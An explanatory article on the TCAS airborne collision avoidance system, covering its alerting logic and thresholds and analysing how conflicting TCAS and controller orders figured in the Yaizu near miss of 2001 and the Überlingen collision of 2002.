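# TCAS, Pilots and Air Traffic Controllers: Timing Hazards and the Question of Authority

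## What does TCAS do, and who else keeps aircraft apart?

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a computer aboard airliners that tracks nearby aircraft by radio and, when a collision threatens, orders the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. It is a last resort, since air traffic controllers normally keep airliners far enough apart that no such order is needed. TCAS issues orders only when that separation has failed or seems about to fail. It works independently of controllers, who usually learn of an order when the pilot reports it by radio. For somewhat less than a minute, a crew can therefore have one instruction from TCAS and a different one from the controller.

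TCAS is one implementation of what international documents call an airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS). TCAS I, a simpler model for smaller aircraft, only warns of traffic. TCAS II also orders manoeuvres, and people in aviation who say "TCAS" usually mean TCAS II.

### The layers of protection

Protection against collision starts with the design of the airspace and the planning of flights, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field. For example, eastbound aircraft cruise at odd thousands of feet and westbound aircraft at even thousands, so opposing traffic is separated vertically before any pilot or controller speaks.

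The controller comes next, watching the traffic on radar and assigning headings, altitudes and speeds. Controllers must keep aircraft apart by a fixed minimum distance, typically either 5 nautical miles (about 9.3 km) horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. A "loss of separation" occurs when two aircraft are closer than both minimums at once, which is a serious error but still far from a collision.

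Controllers have their own alarm, the short-term conflict alert (STCA). This ground system projects radar tracks forward and warns the controller when two aircraft look likely to infringe the minimum distances, according to *Enhanced short-term conflict alert (STCA) with down-linked parameters* by SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for modernising air traffic management. The warning comes up to two minutes ahead, and SESAR Joint Undertaking expects the controller to assess the situation and act at once. Looking further ahead would help little, because aircraft turn and level off, so longer projections produce more false alarms. STCA normally points out the conflict and leaves the controller to decide how to resolve it. An enhanced version also reads some data from the aircraft, such as the altitude the pilots have selected, but STCA and TCAS work independently of each other.

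TCAS acts in roughly the last minute before a possible collision. The oldest protection is for pilots to look out for other aircraft, known as "see and avoid". This is still the main safeguard near small airfields without a control tower, but it doesn't work in cloud and helps little at jet speeds, because two airliners closing head-on at 900 knots (nautical miles per hour) cover ten nautical miles in 40 seconds.

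Together, these safeguards have worked very well. Katz and colleagues estimate that jets worldwide fly more than 75 million hours a year, eight times the 1970 figure, while the risk of a mid-air collision for jet transports has fallen by a factor of nearly a hundred, to about one per 650 million flight hours. It is hard to tell how much of that improvement is due to TCAS, because altitude-reporting transponders, better radar and ground alerts arrived over the same decades.

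### Why the system does without the ground

The idea of a collision-avoidance device aboard the aircraft goes back to 1956, when two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, describes the history in *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (FAA, 2011), its booklet for people who install and use the system. Airlines and authorities wanted something that would act when the controller had failed to keep aircraft apart, so it could not depend on the controller or on ground computers.

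Developing TCAS took three decades. Designs of the late 1960s and early 1970s worked in staged encounters, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that they would sound too many unnecessary alarms around busy airports, and that crews would stop believing them. These designs also protected an aircraft only against others carrying the same equipment. In the mid-1970s, developers turned to the transponder, a radio that answers radar interrogations with an identity code and, in most cases, an altitude. All airliners and many private aircraft already had one, so even the first aircraft equipped with the new system could detect most of the traffic around them.

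After a light aircraft and an airliner collided over San Diego in 1978, the FAA stepped up its work on collision avoidance, and in 1981 it committed to TCAS. Congress made the system compulsory after a private aircraft and a DC-9 airliner collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986. The resulting FAA rule of 1989 covered passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats in US airspace and set a deadline of 1991, which Congress extended to the end of 1993. After a Saudia Boeing 747 and a Kazakh Ilyushin 76 collided in 1996, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, required such equipment worldwide from 2003. ICAO's requirement now covers aircraft with more than 19 seats or a mass above 5,700 kg. The European Union (2025) uses the same limits and accepts either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa, a successor with logic computed by optimisation. The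 *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the agency that coordinates European air traffic, describes version 7.0, the standard in the early 2000s, as obsolete.

TCAS works independently of controllers, but it relies on transponders, as does much of the controller's radar picture. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it goes into standby if its own aircraft's transponder fails. It can warn pilots about an aircraft whose transponder does not report altitude, but it cannot order them to avoid it.

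Because TCAS works independently, it also takes no account of the controller's clearance, the pilot's intentions or the route in the flight computer, according to *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* on SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety. If an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute to a level 1,000 feet below another aircraft, as the controller planned, then when it is 1,500 feet below the other, a straight projection puts the two at the same altitude in 30 seconds. The pilot is about to level off, but TCAS has no data showing this. In such cases the system waits somewhat longer before giving the level aircraft an order, so that the levelling-off has time to appear in the track, but crews still receive unnecessary orders.

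### From first reply to first warning

Two jets fly straight towards each other at the same altitude, between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, each at 450 knots. They close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile every second.

Each aircraft's transponder transmits a short signal with its unique address once a second. The TCAS computer on another aircraft picks up the address and starts to interrogate the transponder, every five seconds at long range and every second once the aircraft come near each other. The delay of the reply gives the distance, and its content gives the altitude. The antenna gives only a rough bearing, which the logic never uses to choose a manoeuvre. The computer uses successive replies to work out how fast the distance is shrinking and how fast the other aircraft is climbing or descending.

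It then estimates the time left. The FAA credits the idea to John Morrell of the Bendix company: measure danger in seconds, because ten miles is ample behind a slow aircraft and very little in front of a fast one. If $r$ is the distance between the aircraft and $\dot r$ its rate of change (negative while they converge), the estimated time to closest approach, tau, is

$$\tau = -\frac{r}{\dot r}$$

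For a slow approach this is useless. An aircraft that drifts sideways towards another at 50 knots would come within half a mile before tau fell to 35 seconds, and a slight turn at that point would leave no time to react. TCAS II therefore uses a modified tau with a distance term, DMOD:

$$\tau_{mod} = -\frac{r^2 - \mathrm{DMOD}^2}{r\,\dot r}$$

When another aircraft is closer than the distance DMOD, the logic treats the time as already up. EUROCONTROL explains in *TCAS II RAs during parallel approaches due to tau–cap mechanism* (2023) that airliners rarely turn harder than one third of the acceleration of gravity, and DMOD is the sideways distance that such a turn would cover within the warning time. For a 35-second warning time, that distance is 1.08 nautical miles, which the designers rounded to 1.1.

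Two thresholds govern the alerts. The first alert is the traffic advisory (TA), a spoken "Traffic, traffic" and an amber symbol on the display. It tells the crew to look for the other aircraft and to get ready, and orders no manoeuvre. The second is the resolution advisory (RA), which orders a vertical manoeuvre or forbids one. The warning times grow with altitude, as the FAA's booklet sets out:

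| Own altitude (feet) | TA (seconds) | RA (seconds) | DMOD for the RA (nautical miles) | Vertical gap the RA aims for (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 | 15 | 0.20 | 300 |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 | 20 | 0.35 | 300 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 | 25 | 0.55 | 350 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 | 30 | 0.80 | 400 |
| 20,000–42,000 | 48 | 35 | 1.10 | 600 |
| above 42,000 | 48 | 35 | 1.10 | 700 |

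Longer warning times would give more protection but also more needless alerts, so the times in the table are a compromise. TCAS issues no RAs below about 1,000 feet.

For the two jets the RA comes when modified tau reaches 35 seconds. With a closing speed of 0.25 nautical miles per second,

$$\frac{r^2 - 1.1^2}{0.25\,r} = 35 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r^2 - 8.75\,r - 1.21 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx 8.9$$

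so the order sounds at about 8.9 nautical miles. Plain tau would have given 8.75, and the distance term hardly matters at this speed. In the sideways drift at 50 knots it matters a great deal: the RA comes at about 1.4 nautical miles instead of 0.5. The same sum for the traffic advisory, with 48 seconds and a distance term of 1.3, gives about 12.1 nautical miles, so the crew has some 13 seconds between the two alerts.

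The controller's minimum is five miles, so in the head-on case the RA sounds about 15 seconds before the aircraft lose legal separation, and in the slow drift it sounds more than four minutes after. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a study of automation in the control room, warned that this mismatch could cause misunderstanding, because controllers think in miles and feet and TCAS works in seconds.

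TCAS tests altitude as well as distance and speed. At this height, it issues an RA only if the aircraft are less than 700 feet apart vertically or are projected to reach the same altitude within the time threshold. Two level aircraft that pass each other with the standard 1,000 feet between them therefore cause no RA.

### How good an estimate tau is

Tau would be exact if the aircraft were going to hit. Usually they are going to miss by some distance $m$. At a relative speed $v$ and with a true time $T$ left to closest approach, the EUROCONTROL paper's derivation comes to

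$$\tau = T + \frac{(m/v)^2}{T}$$

which is always too long. It also stops falling when $T = m/v$ and then rises towards infinity while the aircraft are still converging. An alarm that relied on it could go quiet just as they came closest. The logic deals with this by freezing tau, no longer letting it grow, once the aircraft are within 1.7 nautical miles of each other. A late turn then still produces an RA in time. The cost falls on aircraft making parallel approaches to neighbouring runways, a few of which get an RA about a mile apart though neither has strayed.

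For converging aircraft that are still outside DMOD and will pass within it, modified tau is never longer than the true time to closest approach, and tau is never shorter. Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues proved this in *A Family of Well-Clear Boundary Models for the Integration of UAS*, a NASA paper on unmanned aircraft. The TCAS logic treats the time between modified tau and tau as the window in which a collision could happen, projects the altitudes to each end of that window, and uses the smaller altitude difference.

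The window can be far too wide. Kuchar's *Evaluation of Proposed Changes to the ACAS Modified Tau Calculation* (2006), an MIT Lincoln Laboratory analysis, describes a case with 1.1 miles to go and a closing speed of about 300 knots. The existing formula gives a window of 13 seconds, while an exact solution under the same assumption about turning gives a quarter of a second. In simulations, the exact formula helped in many slow, nearly parallel encounters but did slightly worse than the existing one over all encounters, and Kuchar advised against adopting it. This was typical of efforts to improve TCAS, because its rules depend on each other and making one more accurate does not necessarily improve the whole system.

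### The order and the response

Once the other aircraft counts as a threat, the computer chooses which order to give the pilots in two steps. It first chooses the sense, upward or downward. To do this, it projects a climb and a descent for its own aircraft, compares each with the other aircraft's expected path, and picks whichever gives more vertical distance at closest approach. But it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if staying on the same side gives enough room.

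TCAS then selects the strength of the order, using the mildest one that still achieves the required gap so as to disturb the flight as little as possible. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the required gap is 400 feet and the sense is downward. The options are to limit the climb to 500 feet per minute, stop climbing, descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or descend at 2,500. The first two leave too small a gap, so the crew hears "Descend, descend" and sees a target descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute.

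All these projections assume that the crew starts to respond within five seconds, accelerates at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, and settles at a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. On most aircraft the pilot flies the resolution advisory (RA) by hand, but certain Airbus models can fly it automatically. Under current rules, the crew must follow the RA immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

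In the head-on example, about 35 seconds remain when the order sounds. A pilot who responds exactly as assumed, starting five seconds later, ends up a little over 700 feet above or below the original altitude at closest approach, compared with a target of 600 feet. Each further second of delay reduces that distance by 25 feet, so a ten-second delay uses up the margin. The other aircraft would restore it by manoeuvring in the opposite vertical direction.

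The two computers must choose opposite directions. When one chooses an upward sense, it sends the other a message, repeated every second, that restricts it to downward orders. In most encounters one computer declares the threat slightly earlier, so the other has already received the restriction when it chooses. Sometimes both choose the same sense at the same instant. The aircraft with the higher transponder address, a fixed number unrelated to the encounter, then switches to the opposite sense. Katz and colleagues describe the scheme more simply, as a leader with the lower address and a follower, but in the FAA's account the address decides the initial choice only when there is a tie. The message sets only the direction, and each computer works out the strength of its own order. The message also doesn't show whether the other crew is following its order.

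### When the first order is not enough

The computers recalculate every second. If the other aircraft changes its vertical speed and the projected gap shrinks, they strengthen the order. A limit on climbing can become a descent, and a descent at 1,500 feet per minute can become "Increase descent" at 2,500. The logic assumes the pilot will respond to these later orders within 2.5 seconds, half the time allowed for the first, and with a sharper pull or push of 0.35 times gravity, because the crew should already be alert with hands on the controls.

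If strengthening the order is not enough, the computer can reverse its vertical direction, so a climbing crew hears "Descend, descend NOW". When both aircraft have TCAS, their orders must reverse together. The aircraft with the lower address may reverse its own order and transmit the change, and the other then follows. The logic permits this only once per encounter. Reversal is the remedy when an aircraft moves against its order, but version 7.0 did not always issue one when needed.

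When both crews respond as assumed, the orders become milder. In the head-on example, the aircraft are 600 feet apart less than 20 seconds after the RA, and each crew then hears "Level off, level off". As soon as the distance between the aircraft starts to grow, the computer cancels the order and announces "Clear of conflict". The crew then returns to the altitude the controller last assigned.

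## What happened when TCAS and a controller gave opposite orders?

TCAS cannot make a crew respond, and a controller who notices the same conflict may order a manoeuvre within the same few seconds. In January 2001 and July 2002, one crew followed TCAS while the other followed a controller, and both aircraft descended. The aircraft narrowly missed each other in 2001 but collided in 2002, killing all 71 people aboard the two planes.

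### The near collision off Yaizu

On 31 January 2001 a Japan Airlines Boeing 747-400 left Tokyo's Haneda airport for Okinawa with 411 passengers and 16 crew. Off the coast near Yaizu it crossed paths with another Japan Airlines jet, a DC-10 flying from South Korea to Tokyo's Narita airport. A trainee supervised by an instructor was controlling the traffic. According to the news story *JAL pilot, 2 controllers face charges over near-miss*, the trainee mistakenly told the 747 to descend instead of another aircraft, and the instructor missed the mistake.

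TCAS then ordered the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The trainee had presumably meant his order for the DC-10, in which case it would have agreed with TCAS and the contradiction came from one wrong flight number. The DC-10's crew followed the RA. The 747's crew were descending on the controller's clearance and continued to descend, as Fullbrook (2002) reported in the aviation press.

Besides deferring to the controller, the captain had another reason to descend. According to Tokyo Weekender's *JAL's Near Miss Collision Above Suruga Bay*, he saw the DC-10 approaching at his own altitude and felt that pulling up would be more dangerous, because the engines were giving too little thrust and the aircraft might stall. So he pushed the nose down further. Pilots may still disregard an RA that would endanger the aircraft, so a clearer rule on what to do when an RA conflicts with a controller's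 instruction might not have changed his decision.

Meanwhile the DC-10's captain could see the top of the 747's fuselage and noticed that it was also descending. Fullbrook credits the DC-10's pilot with preventing the collision, while *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001* credits the avoiding action of the 747's crew, which caused 100 injuries on board. The 747's captain estimated the vertical separation at about 10 metres, but the investigators' final figures were 20 to 60 metres vertically and 105 to 165 metres horizontally.

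In an interim report released in June 2001, the investigators attributed the event to muddled communication combined with manoeuvres that went against the warning system's instructions, and they asked the government to study how pilots react to such warnings (The Japan Times, *JAL near collision report released*, 2001). Their final report, published on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision over Überlingen, called for international rules that put the airborne system's orders above the controller's.

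The main lesson in SKYbrary's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), a bulletin for pilots, is to follow the RA. That is sound advice, but the DC-10's crew followed their RA and descended while the 747 was also descending. Even a crew that follows its RA depends on the other crew not flying against theirs.

### One controller in Zurich

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near the town of Überlingen on Lake Constance at 21:35:32 UTC (23:35 local time). One was a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev TU154M flying west from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. The other was a DHL Boeing 757 freighter flying north from Bergamo, Italy, to Brussels with two pilots. Both were cruising at flight level 360, nominally 36,000 feet. Germany had delegated control of this part of its airspace to the Swiss air traffic control company Skyguide, whose Zurich centre was responsible for both aircraft.

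The fullest account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau. Its investigators had the flight data and voice recorders from both aircraft, the radio recordings, and a memory chip from the Tupolev's TCAS computer, which had also stored the altitudes that the Boeing transmitted. They interviewed the controller four times.

The centre's roster assigned two controllers to the night shift, down from three on an earlier roster. At about 21:15 UTC one of them went to rest in a lounge out of earshot. Controllers had done this in quiet hours for years, and management knew and tolerated it. The other controller was responsible for all the centre's traffic, for planning ahead, and for some of the duties of the supervisor and the system manager, who had gone home at about 21:00. His assistant was not qualified to control aircraft.

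That night technicians were also changing the computer systems to redraw the boundaries between control sectors. At 21:13 they switched the controller's radar to a fallback mode. The radar still worked, but it no longer matched new targets with their flight plans automatically, and the minimum horizontal separation rose from 5 to 7 nautical miles. The controller remembered the new minimum, but he didn't know that he had also lost the visual warning of the short-term conflict alert (STCA), and nothing on his screen showed that it was off. The BFU calculated that this warning would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, almost two minutes before he acted. The audible warning sounded only 32 seconds before the collision. Nobody in the room heard it, though later tests found no malfunction.

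The controller at first refused to let the technicians disconnect the main telephone system because he needed it, but he gave in a few minutes later. From 21:23 he had only a backup system, which developed a fault. Then a delayed Airbus A320 came in to land at Friedrichshafen, a regional airport on the lake. The second controller had left to rest before either of them knew about this flight. To guide it, the remaining controller had to use the neighbouring workstation, which had its own radio frequency and a radar screen set to a different scale. He rolled his chair between the two positions and tried seven times to telephone Friedrichshafen, then decided to have the A320's crew contact the airport themselves.

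Controllers at Karlsruhe, who handled neighbouring airspace, saw the danger before the Zurich controller did. Their STCA went off at 21:33:24, more than two minutes before the collision, and they tried eleven times to reach Zurich by telephone. They did not broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency because their rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller before acting outside their own area. The BFU agreed that a broadcast would probably not have helped. At 21:34:37 the main telephone system in Zurich was technically available again, but nobody had told the controller that he could use it. He did not answer the next four calls, three of which came from Karlsruhe.

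An additional system manager and a member of the centre's management, whose job was to liaise between controllers and technicians, were also in the room and could have helped the controller. He took them both for technicians. Neither controller had read the written notices about the work. The BFU considered this a minor omission because the notices did not explain how the work would affect the equipment. Skyguide's risk managers did not know about the work, so nobody had assessed the danger of doing it with only one controller working.

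The BFU considered the fallback radar good enough for safe control and thought one controller could have handled three aircraft. But the controller was working alone, so nobody was there to notice if he made a mistake. He had been involved in another loss of separation in May 2001, also while working a sector alone.

### The last fifty seconds

The two aircraft had been on converging paths at the same level since 21:29:50, when the Boeing reached flight level 360. To keep them properly apart, the controller needed to order the Tupolev down by 21:33:49, but he did not notice the conflict until a minute later.

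*Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) reconstructs the timeline from the viewpoints of both crews and the controller. The table gives a shorter version, using the BFU's times and the distances stored in the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

| Time (UTC) | Miles apart | Event | Controller | Tupolev crew | Boeing crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 9.9 | Both crews receive a TA | Knows nothing of the TAs | Have followed the Boeing on their display for over a minute, see its lights and read an altitude difference of zero | Probably notice the traffic only now; the copilot has left his seat to go to the lavatory |
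| 21:34:49 | 8.5 | Controller tells the Tupolev to expedite its descent to level 350 because of crossing traffic | Has seen the conflict, does not know that RAs are imminent | Were expecting some avoiding action; the instructor orders the descent before the message ends | Captain can hear the order but probably does not connect it with his own situation |
| 21:34:56 | 7.1 | RAs: "climb" for the Tupolev, "descend" for the Boeing. The Tupolev is starting down, and the Boeing follows within two seconds | Knows of neither RA | Have two opposite orders, and don't know that the Boeing's crew must descend | Know their own RA, not what the Tupolev's crew will do |
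| 21:35:03 | 5.7 | Controller repeats his order, because the Tupolev's crew has not replied | Believes the Boeing is level | Have just discussed the contradiction; the repeated order ends the discussion | Descending; the copilot is on his way back, without a headset |
| 21:35:10 | 4.3 | Boeing's RA strengthens to "increase descent" | His screen, renewed two seconds later, shows the Boeing only 100 feet lower | Do not know that the Boeing has an RA | Obey at once; the copilot is back in his seat |
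| 21:35:13 | 3.7 | Controller tells the Tupolev of traffic at 2 o'clock, level 360 | Has both the direction and the level wrong; then considers the problem solved and turns to the A320 | Instructor searches the sky to the right; the Boeing is to the left | Waiting for a gap on the frequency |
| 21:35:19 | 2.5 | Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent" | Misses the report, because the A320 is calling on the other frequency | Do not react | Do not know that the controller has missed their report |
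| 21:35:24 | 1.5 | Tupolev's RA strengthens to "increase climb" | His radar shows the Boeing's descent for the first time, but he is busy with the A320 | Only the copilot comments; the descent continues | Still descending as ordered |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Notices afterwards, when the Tupolev's symbol turns red | Pull up hard one second before | Push fully down two seconds before |

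TCAS and the controller had chosen their directions for unrelated reasons. The Boeing was flying about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, and the BFU found that this difference decided which aircraft TCAS sent down. The controller told the Tupolev to descend, and its paper strip already showed a descent to flight level 350 further along its route. If the Tupolev had been the slightly lower aircraft, TCAS would probably have told its crew to descend, and the controller's late order would have matched.

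The controller could hardly have discovered the contradiction from his screen, which refreshed every 12 seconds and first showed the Boeing clearly descending eight seconds before the collision. The Boeing's crew did not report by radio until 23 seconds after the RA, because the captain was at first flying by hand without his copilot, and then the controller and the Tupolev's instructor were using the frequency. Both of the Boeing's pilots started speaking at once, which garbled the beginning of the report, and they used the call sign of another flight that they often flew. The BFU judged that the crew had acted correctly and had reported at the first opportunity.

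*Causal Analysis of the ACAS/TCAS Sociotechnical System* (Ladkin, 2004) describes three contradictory views of the situation. The controller knew where both aircraft were but not that TCAS had intervened. The Boeing's crew knew about the RA but, according to Ladkin, not the Tupolev's altitude. The Tupolev's crew also knew about the RA, but had reason to believe there was a third aircraft at 2 o'clock, which didn't exist. Ladkin's account of the Boeing's crew is the least certain, because their TCAS display could show relative altitude and the BFU couldn't establish whether they were looking at it.

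### Why the Tupolev kept descending

Five men were in the Tupolev's cockpit. The commander was flying from the left seat under supervision, because the airline required two flights with an instructor before a pilot could fly to Barcelona without one. The instructor in the right seat, the airline's chief pilot, was in command and handled the radio. The regular copilot sat behind them with no assigned duties, beside a navigator and a flight engineer.

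When the controller called, the crew had spent about a minute and a half discussing an aircraft on their TCAS display that was approaching from the left. The commander had reported seeing it only 13 seconds before the call. In the BFU's reconstruction, the controller's order relieved the crew of an uncertainty, because they could see another aircraft at their own level and expected to have to avoid it, and a controller with radar was now telling them how. The instructor ordered the descent before the controller had finished speaking. The RA sounded as the message ended and the nose was going down. The BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

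Three seconds after the RA, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb. The instructor answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the copilot asked, "Descend?" At 21:35:02 the commander pulled the control column back a little. The BFU thinks he was only steadying a descent that had begun abruptly, though he may have been responding late to the RA. The controller then repeated his order, the instructor acknowledged it, and the commander pushed forward again. When the strengthened RA came, the copilot again said that TCAS was commanding a climb, and nobody took up the point. The BFU describes a steep authority gradient in the cockpit and thinks the copilot, who probably understood TCAS best, didn't press his view hard enough to change the instructor's mind.

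The BFU could not establish the instructor's reasons but suggests three, which may have combined. He may have trusted controllers and been reluctant to question them, he may have had reservations about deviating from their orders to follow an RA, or he may not have known TCAS well enough to realise that it would normally give the other aircraft the opposite order. The last possibility matters most, because a pilot who knows that the other crew has probably been told to descend has a strong reason not to descend himself.

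The Tupolev's crew had little practical experience with TCAS. All except the flight engineer had completed a course, with 40 hours of theory and 8 of practice scheduled, but the practice took place aboard a parked aircraft. The airline had no simulator with TCAS and said that none of the pilots had ever experienced a real alert. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, so the airline carried it only on aircraft flying certain foreign routes. In the first half of 2002 the commander had made 12 international flights with the system and the instructor four. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to resolution advisories (RAs) in a simulator, and the captain had done so again a week before the accident. Neither crew had practised responding to an RA that contradicted a controller.

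The Tupolev's flight manual gave the crew contradictory instructions. One passage described the crew's own lookout and correct execution of the controller's instructions as the most important protections against collision, with TCAS as an additional aid. Another said TCAS would help the crew if they had lost contact with the controller. A table of responses described the climb on an RA as a recommendation, yet the manual also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an RA. When the controller told them to descend and TCAS issued a climb RA, the crew could not follow every part of the manual. The TCAS manufacturer's guide, which their training centre used, called the system a backup to air traffic control, and the BFU thought a pilot could read this as giving the controller priority.

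A Russian traffic rule may also have contributed. It required a pilot who met an aircraft at the same level to descend if the other aircraft was on his left and climb if it was on his right. The Boeing was on the Tupolev's left. The rule did not apply in German airspace, and the BFU concluded that right-of-way rules had no practical significance that night, since nobody could judge the other aircraft's path by eye in the dark. Ladkin suggests that the crew may have been in the habit of following it anyway.

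The crew also descended past flight level 350, the level the controller had given them, and were still descending when they collided with the Boeing 110 feet below that level. The instructor had not warned the commander that they were approaching it. The BFU considered this consistent with the crew seeing the order as an urgent escape rather than a change of cruising level. If they had levelled off in time, they would have passed just above the Boeing, by an unplanned margin of about a hundred feet.

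### How the investigators and their critics assign the causes

The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew manoeuvred against their RA. It also named three systemic causes. Skyguide's management had not ensured that controllers staffed every open workstation at night, and it had tolerated leaving one controller alone. The third was that TCAS had been poorly integrated into aviation, and the instructions in international and national rules, manuals and training were incomplete and partly contradictory. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Skyguide received the most criticism and accepted that its controller training and safety management had not worked properly.

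Many of the BFU's recommendations addressed specific failures that night. It called for at least two controllers on active duty at all times in Zurich, an STCA that shows when it is unavailable and keeps sounding until a controller acknowledges it, telephones that reroute incoming calls automatically, and a radar picture that refreshes at least every eight seconds. It also asked ICAO to make the rules on RAs uniform and unambiguous.

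The BFU found no fault in either TCAS unit. A simulation showed that the first RAs would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them, and that the conditions for reversing the RAs were not met. After the accident, many commentators concluded that "the TCAS system" had performed perfectly. Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, objects that the equipment cannot prevent a collision by itself, because pilots have to fly the manoeuvre. He argues that if the collision avoidance system includes the crews, then it failed, because one crew acted contrary to the system's design. The BFU similarly concluded that the system as implemented fell short of its purpose.

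Ladkin goes further and argues that using TCAS was itself a necessary cause of the collision. The Boeing was cleared to fly level at 36,000 feet, and its crew descended only because they followed the RA, as the procedure required. Had they stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed underneath. Ladkin puts the gap at some 600 feet, but the BFU's altitude for the collision implies about 1,100 feet, which strengthens his point. The BFU's analysis of the controller's work similarly concludes that his order, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened.

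Ladkin's argument is valid, and it refutes the idea that TCAS played no part in causing the collision. His test is whether the collision would have happened without a given factor, and several other factors pass it too. The BFU assumes that without the controller's order the Tupolev's crew would have climbed, and if they had, the aircraft would have missed each other. With a working visual STCA, the controller would probably have separated them before either TCAS intervened. The test identifies necessary causes without ranking them, so it doesn't show that the collision was more the fault of TCAS than of the unstaffed position in the control room.

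Ladkin also argues that descending could have been a rational decision. He considers what an ideal reasoner with the Tupolev crew's information would do, without claiming that the crew reasoned this way. If a controller told a crew to descend because of an aircraft that they could not see and that their TCAS did not display, they would infer that it was at their level or above. If they also had a TCAS advisory to climb because of a different aircraft that they could see, descending would take them towards the aircraft they could watch instead of the one they could not locate.

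The timing at Überlingen does not fit this explanation well. The controller gave the wrong position at about 21:35:13, but the instructor had ordered the descent more than 15 seconds earlier and had already confirmed it to his crew and to the controller. Until then, the crew had heard only of unspecified crossing traffic and could see one aircraft that matched. The nonexistent aircraft may have helped to keep them descending, and it certainly made the instructor look the wrong way. But to explain the original decision we need the BFU's account, which stresses trust in controllers, weak training and an ambiguous manual.

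The disagreement matters most for the remedy. The BFU wanted pilots to follow an RA even against a controller's instruction, unless it was too dangerous. It argued that a crew has nothing better than TCAS to base a decision on in those seconds. Ladkin calls this premature because researchers had proved the logic correct for two aircraft but not for every encounter among three, and because the rule would limit the commander's traditional responsibility for the final decision. A controller may also know of an aircraft that TCAS cannot detect, for example one whose transponder has failed. But a crew with half a minute left has no quick way to tell whether the controller knows of such an aircraft or has made a mistake, as the controller at Überlingen had.

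## Why did a few seconds decide the outcome?

Any rule about whom to obey assumes the crew has two orders to choose between. For seven seconds over Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew had only the controller's order to descend, and they were already switching off the autopilot to follow it when the RA sounded. If the controller had spoken half a minute earlier, TCAS would probably have sent the Boeing up. If he had spoken 20 seconds later, the Boeing would probably have been well on its way down while the Tupolev was still level. In either case, the Tupolev's crew could have ignored TCAS and survived.

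### Partial and slightly old information

TCAS had the newest data but received nothing the controller or the crews said. The controller could talk to both crews, but his radar picture was up to 12 seconds old, and he missed the Boeing crew's report of their descent.

In *Work Practice Simulation of Complex Human-Automation Systems in Safety Critical Situations*, a NASA study of the accident, Clancey, Linde and colleagues (2013) reconstruct how the radar delay affected what the controller saw. A radar antenna rotates, so it updates aircraft in different directions at different moments. Clancey and colleagues estimate that its sweep reached the Tupolev, to the east, about three seconds before the Boeing, to the south. The screen at 21:35:12 therefore combined readings from different moments. It probably showed the Tupolev near 35,600 feet and the Boeing at 35,900, a gap of 300 feet that seemed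 to be opening, when both aircraft were actually at about the same altitude. The controller finished speaking to the Tupolev at 21:35:17 and would have had to watch the screen for another seven seconds to see that the Boeing was descending too. Clancey and colleagues count this delay among the causes of the collision.

Each action also changed the situation the others were responding to. The Tupolev was descending on the controller's order, so the gap that the Boeing's TCAS was trying to open did not grow. TCAS therefore strengthened its order, and the Boeing descended faster. The Tupolev's crew were discussing the contradiction instead of replying, so the controller repeated his order, which ended the discussion. Clancey and colleagues describe the two aircraft as chasing each other down. The collision was an emergent effect of the timing and position of several actors, and nobody could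 have predicted it by studying any one of them.

TCAS also took 28 seconds to strengthen its first order to the Tupolev's crew, compared with 14 seconds for the Boeing's. During those 28 seconds, the controller spoke to the Tupolev's crew twice.

Clancey and colleagues think the BFU's finding that the Tupolev's crew manoeuvred against their RA gives too little weight to the sequence of events, because the crew had already begun to descend when the RA came. They suggest that people in danger tend to continue what they have started, and that the crew may never have weighed the controller's authority against that of TCAS. This is plausible, but they offer no experimental evidence, and the cockpit recording partly contradicts it because the copilot and the instructor discussed the two orders.

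### How well Perrow's theory fits

The sociologist Charles Perrow described accidents of this kind in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. His theory rests on two concepts, "complex interaction" and "tight coupling". A complex interaction is a sequence of events that people can't make sense of in time, either because nobody intended it or because operators don't recognise what designers intended. In a tightly coupled system, according to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, delays are impossible, steps must come in a fixed order, only one method works, and there is little slack in equipment or staff.

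A system with both properties is dangerous because small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw and then spread before anyone understands them. Perrow calls the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are very rare.

Much of this fits Überlingen. A dead telephone, a late Airbus, a missing visual alarm and a colleague asleep down the corridor were each manageable on their own. The last half minute was very tightly coupled because aircraft cannot stop and wait, and once the Boeing was descending on its RA, the Tupolev had to stay above it.

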